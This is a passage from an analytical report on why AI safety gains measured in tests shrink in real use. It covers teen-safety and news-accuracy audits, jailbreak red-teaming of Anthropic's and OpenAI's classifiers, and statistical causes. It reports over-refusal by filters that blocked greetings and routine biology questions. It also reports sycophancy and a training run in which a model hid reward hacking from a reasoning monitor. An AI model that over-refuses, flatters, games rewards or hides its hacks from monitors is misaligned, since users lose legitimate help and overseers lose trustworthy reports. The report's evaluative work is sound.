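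The teen settings may not have caused all of these changes. Common Sense Media warns that any change to the underlying model between the two periods would have the same effect on its results. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 that August, and the new version failed more often on self-harm in OpenAI's tests with simulated users, although OpenAI's online experiments showed no increase. The drop in hotline referrals only weakly supports the simulated tests, because leaving out a hotline is a less serious failure than breaking OpenAI's safety rules.

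Some announced features had little effect. OpenAI had promised that when teenagers asked ChatGPT to do their homework, reminders would steer them towards a tutoring mode. In 80 runs with that mode off, the reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80% of runs. ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play both before and after the launch.

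OpenAI disputed the results for parental alerts. Testers had created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and made explicit disclosures for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI said much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told Common Sense Media that the controls take about three hours to become fully active after two accounts are linked. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that.

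OpenAI's objection may therefore explain part of the result but not all of it. CCDH also found few alerts. Its four parent accounts received three in total, all about suicide and self-harm, and the American and Canadian parents received none. Common Sense Media did get alerts on accounts its testers had used for weeks, so a short test on a new account may understate how well the feature works for long-term users.

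Audits that send prompts one at a time can have the opposite bias. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025) found that chatbots often replied appropriately to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges but did much worse in longer conversations. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The two organisations used different conversations and definitions of a good reply, either of which could explain much of the disagreement.

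### Factual errors

The legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters look up legal documents before answering, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". In 2024, Stanford University researchers led by Varun Magesh tested the two companies' tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

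LexisNexis's tool and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, compared with 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The first two tools therefore hallucinated about 60% less often than GPT-4, and the Westlaw tool about 23% less often. These are real improvements, but far from what the word "free" implies. LexisNexis's claim could still be literally true, because a link can lead to a genuine case that doesn't support the answer.

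Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers, or none, to more than 60% of the questions. So although it hallucinated on the same share of all questions as LexisNexis's tool, nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for LexisNexis's. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product for such questions, then gave them access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated more often. Legal tools have changed a lot since then, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

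The broadest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by AIB, a broadcasters' trade association. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

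An earlier study by the BBC alone had found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 45% in this one. The difference is not a reliable measure of improvement because the second study added other broadcasters and languages, and the EBU warns against comparing the totals directly. The EBU's comparison of the BBC's own results from both studies shows some improvement but still many errors. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, so the study can't confirm or refute OpenAI's later claims about GPT-5.

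NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, repeatedly tests ten leading chatbots on claims known to be false. It phrases some prompts as neutral questions and others as if the claim were true. The share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. During that year, developers announced models that hallucinated less.

Much of that rise came from chatbots no longer declining to answer. In 2024 they gave no real answer to 31% of the prompts, and a year later they answered all of them. The share of prompts for which they debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the failure rate rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the doubling in the headline figure. NewsGuard attributes the deterioration partly to web search, which helps a chatbot discuss recent events but can also lead it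 to sites that spread the false claim.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 look far better than those from any of these audits, but they too depended heavily on the questions. The improvement was much larger on typical ChatGPT prompts than on a short factual quiz. Suppose a new model cuts errors from 10% to 4% on everyday questions but only from 50% to 45% on difficult questions about the news. If everyday questions make up 95% of traffic, the developer can correctly report that errors halved, from 12% to 6%, while an auditor who asks only the news questions will correctly find that they fell by a tenth.

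Answer length also matters. If each answer contains ten claims and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of answers will contain an error. A new model that halves the error rate per claim but makes twice as many claims will still have errors in about 40% of its answers. The developer can report that false claims are half as common, even though a reader who checks whole answers sees no improvement.

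Auditors also count faults that a developer's test for false claims leaves out. The guide that the EBU published with the broadcasters' study lists inaccurate attribution, overconfident tone and refusal to answer legitimate news questions among these faults. In the study, 45% of answers had a significant problem. At least 25% of answers had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy, so eliminating every major inaccuracy would have lowered the 45% figure to 25% at best.

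### Flattery and friendliness

Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues found that bad behaviour on the ChatGPT website fell by about two-thirds, which is close to the fall in sycophancy that OpenAI measured in live use. The two measures are too different for the match to mean much, but both show a large fall.

OpenAI updated its rules for users under 18 for the August 2026 launch of its teenage accounts. The rules state that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up to accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. Most of the replies were functionally identical across the two periods, and several were nearly the same word for word. When a user mentioned that friends were worried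 about how much the user talked to ChatGPT, it answered in both periods that the user didn't have to stop.

On this evidence, the new rules made little difference to how ChatGPT talked to teenagers. No one can calculate how much of any lab improvement carried over to the product, because OpenAI published no safety data for individual features and may never have measured an improvement in this behaviour. The result shows that users may see no change when a developer announces a new standard.

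Auditors do not always agree on whether fewer follow-ups are an improvement. CCDH criticised GPT-5 for encouraging users to continue risky conversations. A year later, Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for asking too few questions in a crisis. Before the teen launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the most serious prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the user was safe. Afterwards only 13% did, although ChatGPT still offered to keep talking. A test that counts every follow-up as an attempt to hold the user's attention would score the loss of those safety checks as an improvement.

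### Prompt choice and the auditors' interests

An outside audit can show whether a product got better or worse on the auditor's prompts, but not how often users meet the problem. Multiplying CCDH's 53% by OpenAI's estimate of how many messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts would not give the share of messages that get harmful answers, because CCDH wrote its prompts to test the guardrails and most people in distress probably write something else. Common Sense Media says in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that it tries to imitate the topics and questions that young people raise. That makes its prompts more realistic, but it still chooses how often each topic appears.

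The choice of examples can also mislead. CCDH publicised prompts that GPT-4o had refused and GPT-5 had answered. The totals imply at least 11 such prompts, but there may also be many that GPT-5 handled better. A reader who sees only the publicised prompts will think that GPT-5 is consistently worse.

CCDH has an interest in finding failures. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that its chief executive cited the GPT-5 comparison to the New York City Council, and that the group asked supporters for donations to fund its research. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the group was calling itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm and said that its earlier research was helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The group argued there that the stakes are "too high for safeguards to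 fail even once". A fix that prevents nine failures in ten does not meet that standard, so the group naturally looks for the prompts that still get through.

Other auditors have interests of their own. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers and supply much of the news that chatbots summarise, so they have reason to care about missing credit as well as false statements. NewsGuard sells AI companies data about false claims. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, even though it receives money from OpenAI.

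None of this makes the results false, and developers have at least as strong an interest in their own results. An auditor can limit the influence of its interests by fixing the prompts and scoring rules before it sees any answers, and by hiding from graders which version produced each answer. Common Sense Media took the first precaution when its psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts needed a crisis resource. But it did not measure how often its testers would give the same reply the same score, which matters when the changes being measured are only ten percentage points.

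## Jailbreak defences and over-refusal in live use

A jailbreak defence can look strong by blocking too much, so any claim about one needs both its block rate (the share of harmful requests it stops) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests it stops). Even a tiny false-positive rate matters, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 from people who want help with a chemical weapon. A defence with a block rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% stops 95 of the attacks and 40,000 of the harmless requests. If *b* is the block rate, *f* the false-positive rate, *A* the number of attacks and *H* the number of harmless requests, the share of blocked requests that are real attacks is

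$$\frac{bA}{bA + fH} = \frac{95}{95 + 40{,}000} \approx 0.24\%.$$

A stricter setting that blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests would stop four more attacks a day but block another 60,000 harmless requests. That could still be worthwhile if a single missed attack might kill thousands of people, which is why developers accept stricter filters for weapons than for most other subjects.

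Serious misuse seems to be rare. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 research efforts of possible concern. Anthropic couldn't be certain whether the people involved meant harm, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. If the developer can't tell which requests were attacks, it can't calculate a block rate for live use. Developers' published block rates come from attacks that they or their testers made.

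### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around its Claude models. The defence is based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted ones is forbidden. A language model writes many sample requests and answers for each rule, then translates, rephrases and disguises them. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these samples. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as Claude writes it and can cut it off.

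Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people tried, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so it was too strict to release.

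Most of those refusals may have added little security. Sharma and colleagues improved their training method, partly by greatly expanding the list of permitted content, and replayed a sample of the participants' attacks against the new classifiers. These let fewer attacks through than the prototype had, and their false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. But the replay favours the new version, because the participants had designed their attacks to beat the old one.

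The best-known figures for the deployable system come from a version with narrower rules, which cover only chemical weapons. The success rate of automatically generated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic used for the estimate, which was not a statistically significant increase. The broader rules had a false-positive rate more than four times as high, so whether a defence rarely blocks harmless requests depends on how many subjects it covers.

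In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions and together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

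The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could investigate suspicious users and update its defences. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week.

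The 4.4% success rate is compatible with the universal jailbreak because the rate is an average over a fixed set of attacks, while a person needs only one attack that works and can then reuse it. Before the challenge, Anthropic had described the deployable system as about as robust as the prototype, based on synthetic tests. Once people could adapt their attacks to the new system, they found a universal jailbreak, which testers had not found in the prototype.

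### The second generation

Further testing showed that the two separate classifiers could miss a harmful exchange if neither the request nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive designs that address this. The first is an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. The second saves computing power by putting a lightweight classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive one. In the third, the front filter is a probe, a very small calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

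Paid testers attacked all three designs and the old one. In the table, an attack is a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Design | Serious breaches | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Production queries refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
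|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | None by paid testers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had only one serious breach, a rate 73% lower than the old design's. If the two designs were equally strong, chance would still produce a result at least this good about one time in seven. The evidence is better for the three new designs together, which had eight breaches in 993,000 attempts. That rate is 57% lower than the old design's, and chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 20. Even this comparison is approximate, because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

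The testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final version is weak evidence that none exists. They spent about 1,736 hours on it, less than half as long as participants had spent on the public challenge. The two-stage filter also withstood the paid testers, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic ran the final version of its new jailbreak classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and it refused 0.05% of queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation. The 87% comes from comparing the new rate with an earlier 0.38-percentage-point rise in the share of conversations refused, measured on a small sample. The two aren't directly comparable, because one conversation can contain many queries.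 When Cunningham and colleagues measured the first generation by query, it refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final version, whose clearest advantage is that it needs less computation.

The false-positive rate held up well between test and production. Anthropic set thresholds so that the old design and the exchange classifier would each refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. In production, they refused 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. Ordinary users, unlike attackers, don't change their questions to get round a filter, so a sample of past conversations can be a good guide to how often the filter will block them.

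### Fixed tests against skilled people

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Because this result doesn't show which defences are stronger, the institute also measures how long an expert needs to break each system.

Biological misuse took 40 times as long to unlock on one leading system as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. This comparison covers only two systems, so it shows how much a defence can improve, but not how much the typical one has improved. Protection also varies by subject. Davies reports that biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, compared with ten minutes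 for other harmful content.

In Davies's data, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credits the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

More recent systems are still vulnerable. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the updates had helped.

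Fixed tests give a far more favourable impression. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to between 99.5% and 99.9% of prompts that contained known jailbreaks, depending on the subject. Its predecessor, o3, had scored between 98.5% and 99.5%. The same document describes how GPT-5 Thinking fared when people could adapt their attacks to get information about biological weapons:

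- Participants on a public red-teaming platform made 28,367 attempts, of which about 1% got past the model. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor, a second model that checks replies, would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors.
- Nineteen people with doctorates in biology reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. Three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three.
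- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours and found a possible way past all the safeguards, but it made the model's answers much worse.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged information about the monitor, found several jailbreaks that beat the model's own training without reducing its abilities. One evaded every safeguard, and OpenAI said it was fixing the weakness.

The public's success rate per attempt, about 1%, is not very different from the failure rate of up to 0.5% on the fixed test. The fixed test missed the effect of persistence, expertise and inside knowledge. Even so, OpenAI argues that anyone developing the institute's most successful attack on the live product would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account, a protection that a test of single prompts doesn't measure.

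In exchange, OpenAI accepted false alarms, acknowledging that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where dangerous content is much rarer, as in the chemical-weapons filter example.

Gains from the model's own training were similar on two tests. The rate of unsafe answers to experts' adversarial prompts fell 54%, from 17.1% for o3 to 7.9% for GPT-5 Thinking. On risky prompts selected from production, it fell 57%, from 10.1% to 4.3%. The second result is encouraging because those prompts are closer to real use, but they are still a fixed set.

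### From refusals to partial answers

A model can refuse too much even without a filter around it. Some chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 declined harmless questions that sounded dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily, and said the new models did so much less. Researchers also began to test for over-refusal directly. For example, Sharma and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds so that refusals on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test published in 2024, rose by at most five percentage points.

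When a question could come from either a student or an attacker, refusing fails the student and answering in full may help the attacker. OpenAI adopted safe-completion for GPT-5 to allow a safe partial answer, which might explain how vaccines are made without giving a laboratory procedure for growing the virus.

The safety gains that OpenAI reported for safe-completion training come from controlled experiments and from a comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. The gains were largest on questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, and responses were also substantially more helpful. The comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3 doesn't measure live use, although OpenAI calls it a production comparison because both models were released products. The two models also differ in many ways besides safe-completion training, so the controlled experiments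 are better evidence about the method.

Human testers who didn't know which model was which also tended to judge GPT-5 Thinking safer. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, who tried to get help planning violent attacks, did so in 65% of comparisons. In a similar exercise on biological weapons the figure was 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. OpenAI attributes the 65% result partly to safe-completion and partly to differences in how much detail the models gave.

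On difficult conversations representative of production, the standard GPT-5 model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and non-violent crime, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion. It did significantly worse there on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual content low in severity. The difference may arise because a question about chemicals often has a safe and useful partial answer, while a request to write a threat usually doesn't.

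These comparisons don't show how often GPT-5 refused harmless questions from ordinary users. For biology, OpenAI expected some over-refusal because it had deliberately made its rules cautious. The change probably improved refusal calibration, but calculating how much of the lab improvement held up in deployment would require over-refusal rates from live traffic before and after the change.

### Fable 5 and the cost of strict filters

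Both jailbreaks and over-refusals became public within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

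Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. It led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says that it had set the filters to block many probably harmless requests, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and that the bypass only let through requests within this margin.

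Whether the safeguards held therefore depends on the standard. Within three days of launch, they failed to block something they were set to block. But no one had shown that they allowed a kind of harm that other models couldn't already cause. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being judged by the second standard, although it reports that the US government's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

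Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only the attack that the classifier was built to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block new attacks. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Users were already complaining before that change. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, in The Register, collected reports of blocked greetings and of a refusal to edit a security architect's résumé. An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology filter. Anthropic had warned at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests, and promised to reduce the number. These complaints don't establish a false-positive rate, but they show that the errors affected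 very ordinary requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions go to a less capable model, so users usually get a weaker answer instead of none. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

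An 85% reduction would matter to many people who ask about symptoms or laboratory results. But Anthropic did not publish the starting rate, so the share of biology questions wrongly blocked could have fallen from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. It also did not publish block rates for dangerous requests before and after the update, and reported only that the new filter would still generally catch them. A filter can always reduce its false positives by blocking less, so the update's effect on security is unclear.

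Developers' false-positive rates can also leave out some of the legitimate work that their filters block. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should block includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its own systems. This work is legal and common, but the filter can't determine whether the person asking has permission. A block therefore counts as a false positive if it stops a programmer from fixing an ordinary bug, but not if it stops a penetration tester. Similarly, the August update still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

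Over-refusal can also return with a new model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a September 2026 comparison in which a researcher who works with genetic data asked several models about preparing clinical samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the accompanying notice said that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did all the open-weight models (those anyone can download) in the comparison. A molecular biologist scored the two best answers, both from open-weight models, at 85%. The comparison used only one question, and according to the article, Claude's filters can be erratic even within one release.

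Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Opus 5. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company has started a programme that gives verified life-science professionals access to models with looser biology filters, so that it can let a vaccine researcher's question through without relaxing the filter for everyone else.

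## Why theory predicts that a measured gain will shrink

A gain can shrink in deployment even if the developer ran the test correctly and the fix works as intended. Real users may send a different mix of inputs from the one tested. Luck also inflates results when developers choose prompts because a model happened to fail them, or versions because they happened to do well. Training on an imperfect measure of good behaviour can raise the score without improving the behaviour. Some harms also require only a single failure. Luck mostly makes a gain look larger than it is, though it can also lead a developer to accept a change that makes the product worse. A different mix of inputs or an imperfect measure can turn a real gain on the test into a loss in deployment.

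### A different mix of inputs

Suppose input type *i* makes up a share *s* of traffic and the model fails on it at rate *f*. The production rate is

$$P = \sum_i s_i f_i.$$

A test of hard prompts measures the failure rate on those prompts only, while the production failure rate also includes failures on all other prompts. Suppose a fix cuts failures on hard prompts from 20% to 5%, a fall of 75%. If hard prompts are 1% of traffic, and the model fails on 0.1% of other prompts both before and after the fix, the production failure rate falls from 0.299% to 0.149%, or by about 50%. The retained share is the production reduction divided by the test reduction, or about 0.67.

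If a fix affects only the hard prompts, the retained share equals the fraction of the old production failures that came from those prompts. Here, hard prompts caused about two-thirds of those failures. If they had made up only 0.1% of traffic, they would have caused a sixth, and the same fix would have cut production failures by about 12.5%.

A fix can make production worse overall if it causes enough new failures on ordinary prompts. In the original example, this happens once the failure rate on those prompts passes 0.25%. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably miss that change, since it would mean two or three failures instead of one. Users can also cancel the gain by sending more hard prompts. If these rose from 1% to 4% of traffic, almost all of the improvement would disappear. GPT-5.2's rate of disallowed sexual content rose as users' conversations became riskier, which may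 be a similar effect.

### Regression to the mean

A model can fail on a prompt once and answer it well the next time. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 1,000 prompts. A developer runs each prompt once and keeps the 500 or so failures as a test set. When the developer runs the same model on that test set, it fails on only about 250 prompts. Failures seem to have halved, although nobody changed the model and users would notice no difference.

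If *p* is the chance that the model fails on a given prompt, the expected failure rate when the developer retests the selected prompts is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]},$$

where *E* is the average over all the prompts before selection. This is below 100% unless the model always fails on every prompt that it can fail at all. *StudentEval* (2023), a benchmark of coding prompts written by students, includes real cases. Some prompts had failed when a student tried them but succeeded more than 80% of the time when researchers ran them repeatedly.

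The effect can also make a worse model look better. If a new model failed on those 1,000 prompts 60% of the time instead of 50%, it would fail on about 300 of the 500 selected ones and appear to fail 40% less often.

Rerunning the old model on the selected prompts gives a fairer baseline, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two models each fail consistently on 1% of production prompts, and only half of those prompts are the same. On a test set made from the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, even though they fail equally often in production. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts may favour newer models in this way.

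Prompts that a model has passed have the opposite bias. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for ways to predict which apparently safe prompts will fail after more attempts. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, so a short test would often count it as safe.

### Picking the winner

Developers often test several versions and release the one with the best score. That score is partly luck, an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described for business decisions. If *K* versions are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the best score overstates the winner's quality by an average of

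$$\sigma\kappa_K,$$

where κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four versions, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose ten versions all fail on 20% of prompts, just like the model they would replace. A test of 400 prompts has noise of about two percentage points, so the best-scoring version will appear to fail on only about 17%. The developer will measure a 15% reduction in failures, even though no version is better than the current model.

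Choosing the best scorer still helps when the versions really differ. If their true failure rates also vary by about two points, the best scorer out of ten will look about 4.4 points better than the average version, but only about 2.2 points of that gain will be real. Larger tests reduce the overstatement, though slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many prompts.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that luck had added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on each of 14 public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

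The overstatement can be much larger when a developer reuses a small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 test questions, the final test score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

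Luck can also lead a developer to accept harmful changes. Suppose a change makes a model two points worse and the test has noise of two points. About one time in six, the change will look like an improvement, by an average of one point. If a developer tries ten such changes, there is an 82% chance that at least one will look like an improvement. Hu and Tang show that repeatedly selecting changes this way can steadily reduce true performance while every accepted change appears to be a gain. Testing the chosen version and the old one on fresh prompts removes the bias on average, but a small test is still noisy. With 64 questions, Hu and Tang found that single estimates of the gain were typically off by about six points.

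### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. AI developers face the same problem because they can't train a model directly on good behaviour. They use a proxy, such as users' ratings or a grader's score, and training can raise the proxy without improving behaviour.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

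- **Regressional:** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise. Picking the winner is an example.
- **Extremal:** The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not at extreme values. Friendly replies may be better than curt ones, but the most effusive reply is seldom the best.
- **Causal:** The developer raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that tend to be long. A model trained to write longer answers won't necessarily become more informative.
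- **Adversarial:** Someone with different goals takes advantage of the proxy, as when attackers learn which words a filter looks for.

The regressional variant usually just shrinks a gain, but it can make a product worse if noise leads the developer to accept harmful changes. The other three can cause a reversal even when the scores contain no noise, and a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how. A model can give three replies to a prompt:

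| Reply | Frequency before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sound at first, because it ranks the two common replies correctly. But the rare reply C gets the highest reward and is the worst of the three. In a standard model of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each reply *y* by an amount that depends on its reward *r*:

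$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here π₀ is the model before training and β is the strength of the training. As β increases, average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86, because A displaces B. It then falls towards 0.4 as C takes over, while the average reward keeps rising. Light training would improve the model, but much stronger training with the same reward would make it worse than before training.

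*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to a model's replies to users who state a false belief. Suppose the model agrees with the user in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. If every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, training with β = 2 raises agreement to 54%. If agreeing replies earn 0.5 less, agreement falls to 14%. Raters who like agreement can make agreeing replies earn more, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have done the same when GPT-4o was trained.

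The harm a proxy can do depends on how often it is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that if the proxy's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the goal, choosing higher scores becomes less useful but not harmful. If very large errors are common enough, higher scores are eventually associated with worse results. They also simulate a recommendation system that changes its users' preferences, and warn that tests on fixed data can't detect this feedback.

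A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, produced a reversal of this kind (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, where words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less common. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement. If the wording were the test and the solutions were production, the retained share would be −0.43.

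### Harms that need only one failure

Many tests report an average failure rate per attempt, but a jailbreaker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If a fix halves the success rate to 0.5%, that chance falls only to 78%, a relative reduction of 18%. If the outcome that matters is whether the attacker ever succeeds, the retained share is therefore about 0.36 (18% divided by 50%), even though the fix works as well on each attempt as it did in the test. The attacker can get back to a 95% chance by making about 600 attempts.

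Real attempts aren't independent, so someone who repeats the same failed request may do worse than the formula suggests, and someone who learns from each refusal may do better. But if attackers' methods and number of attempts stay the same, a lower success rate on every attempt can't increase their chance of eventually succeeding, so this mechanism shrinks gains without reversing them.

### When a result carries over to another population

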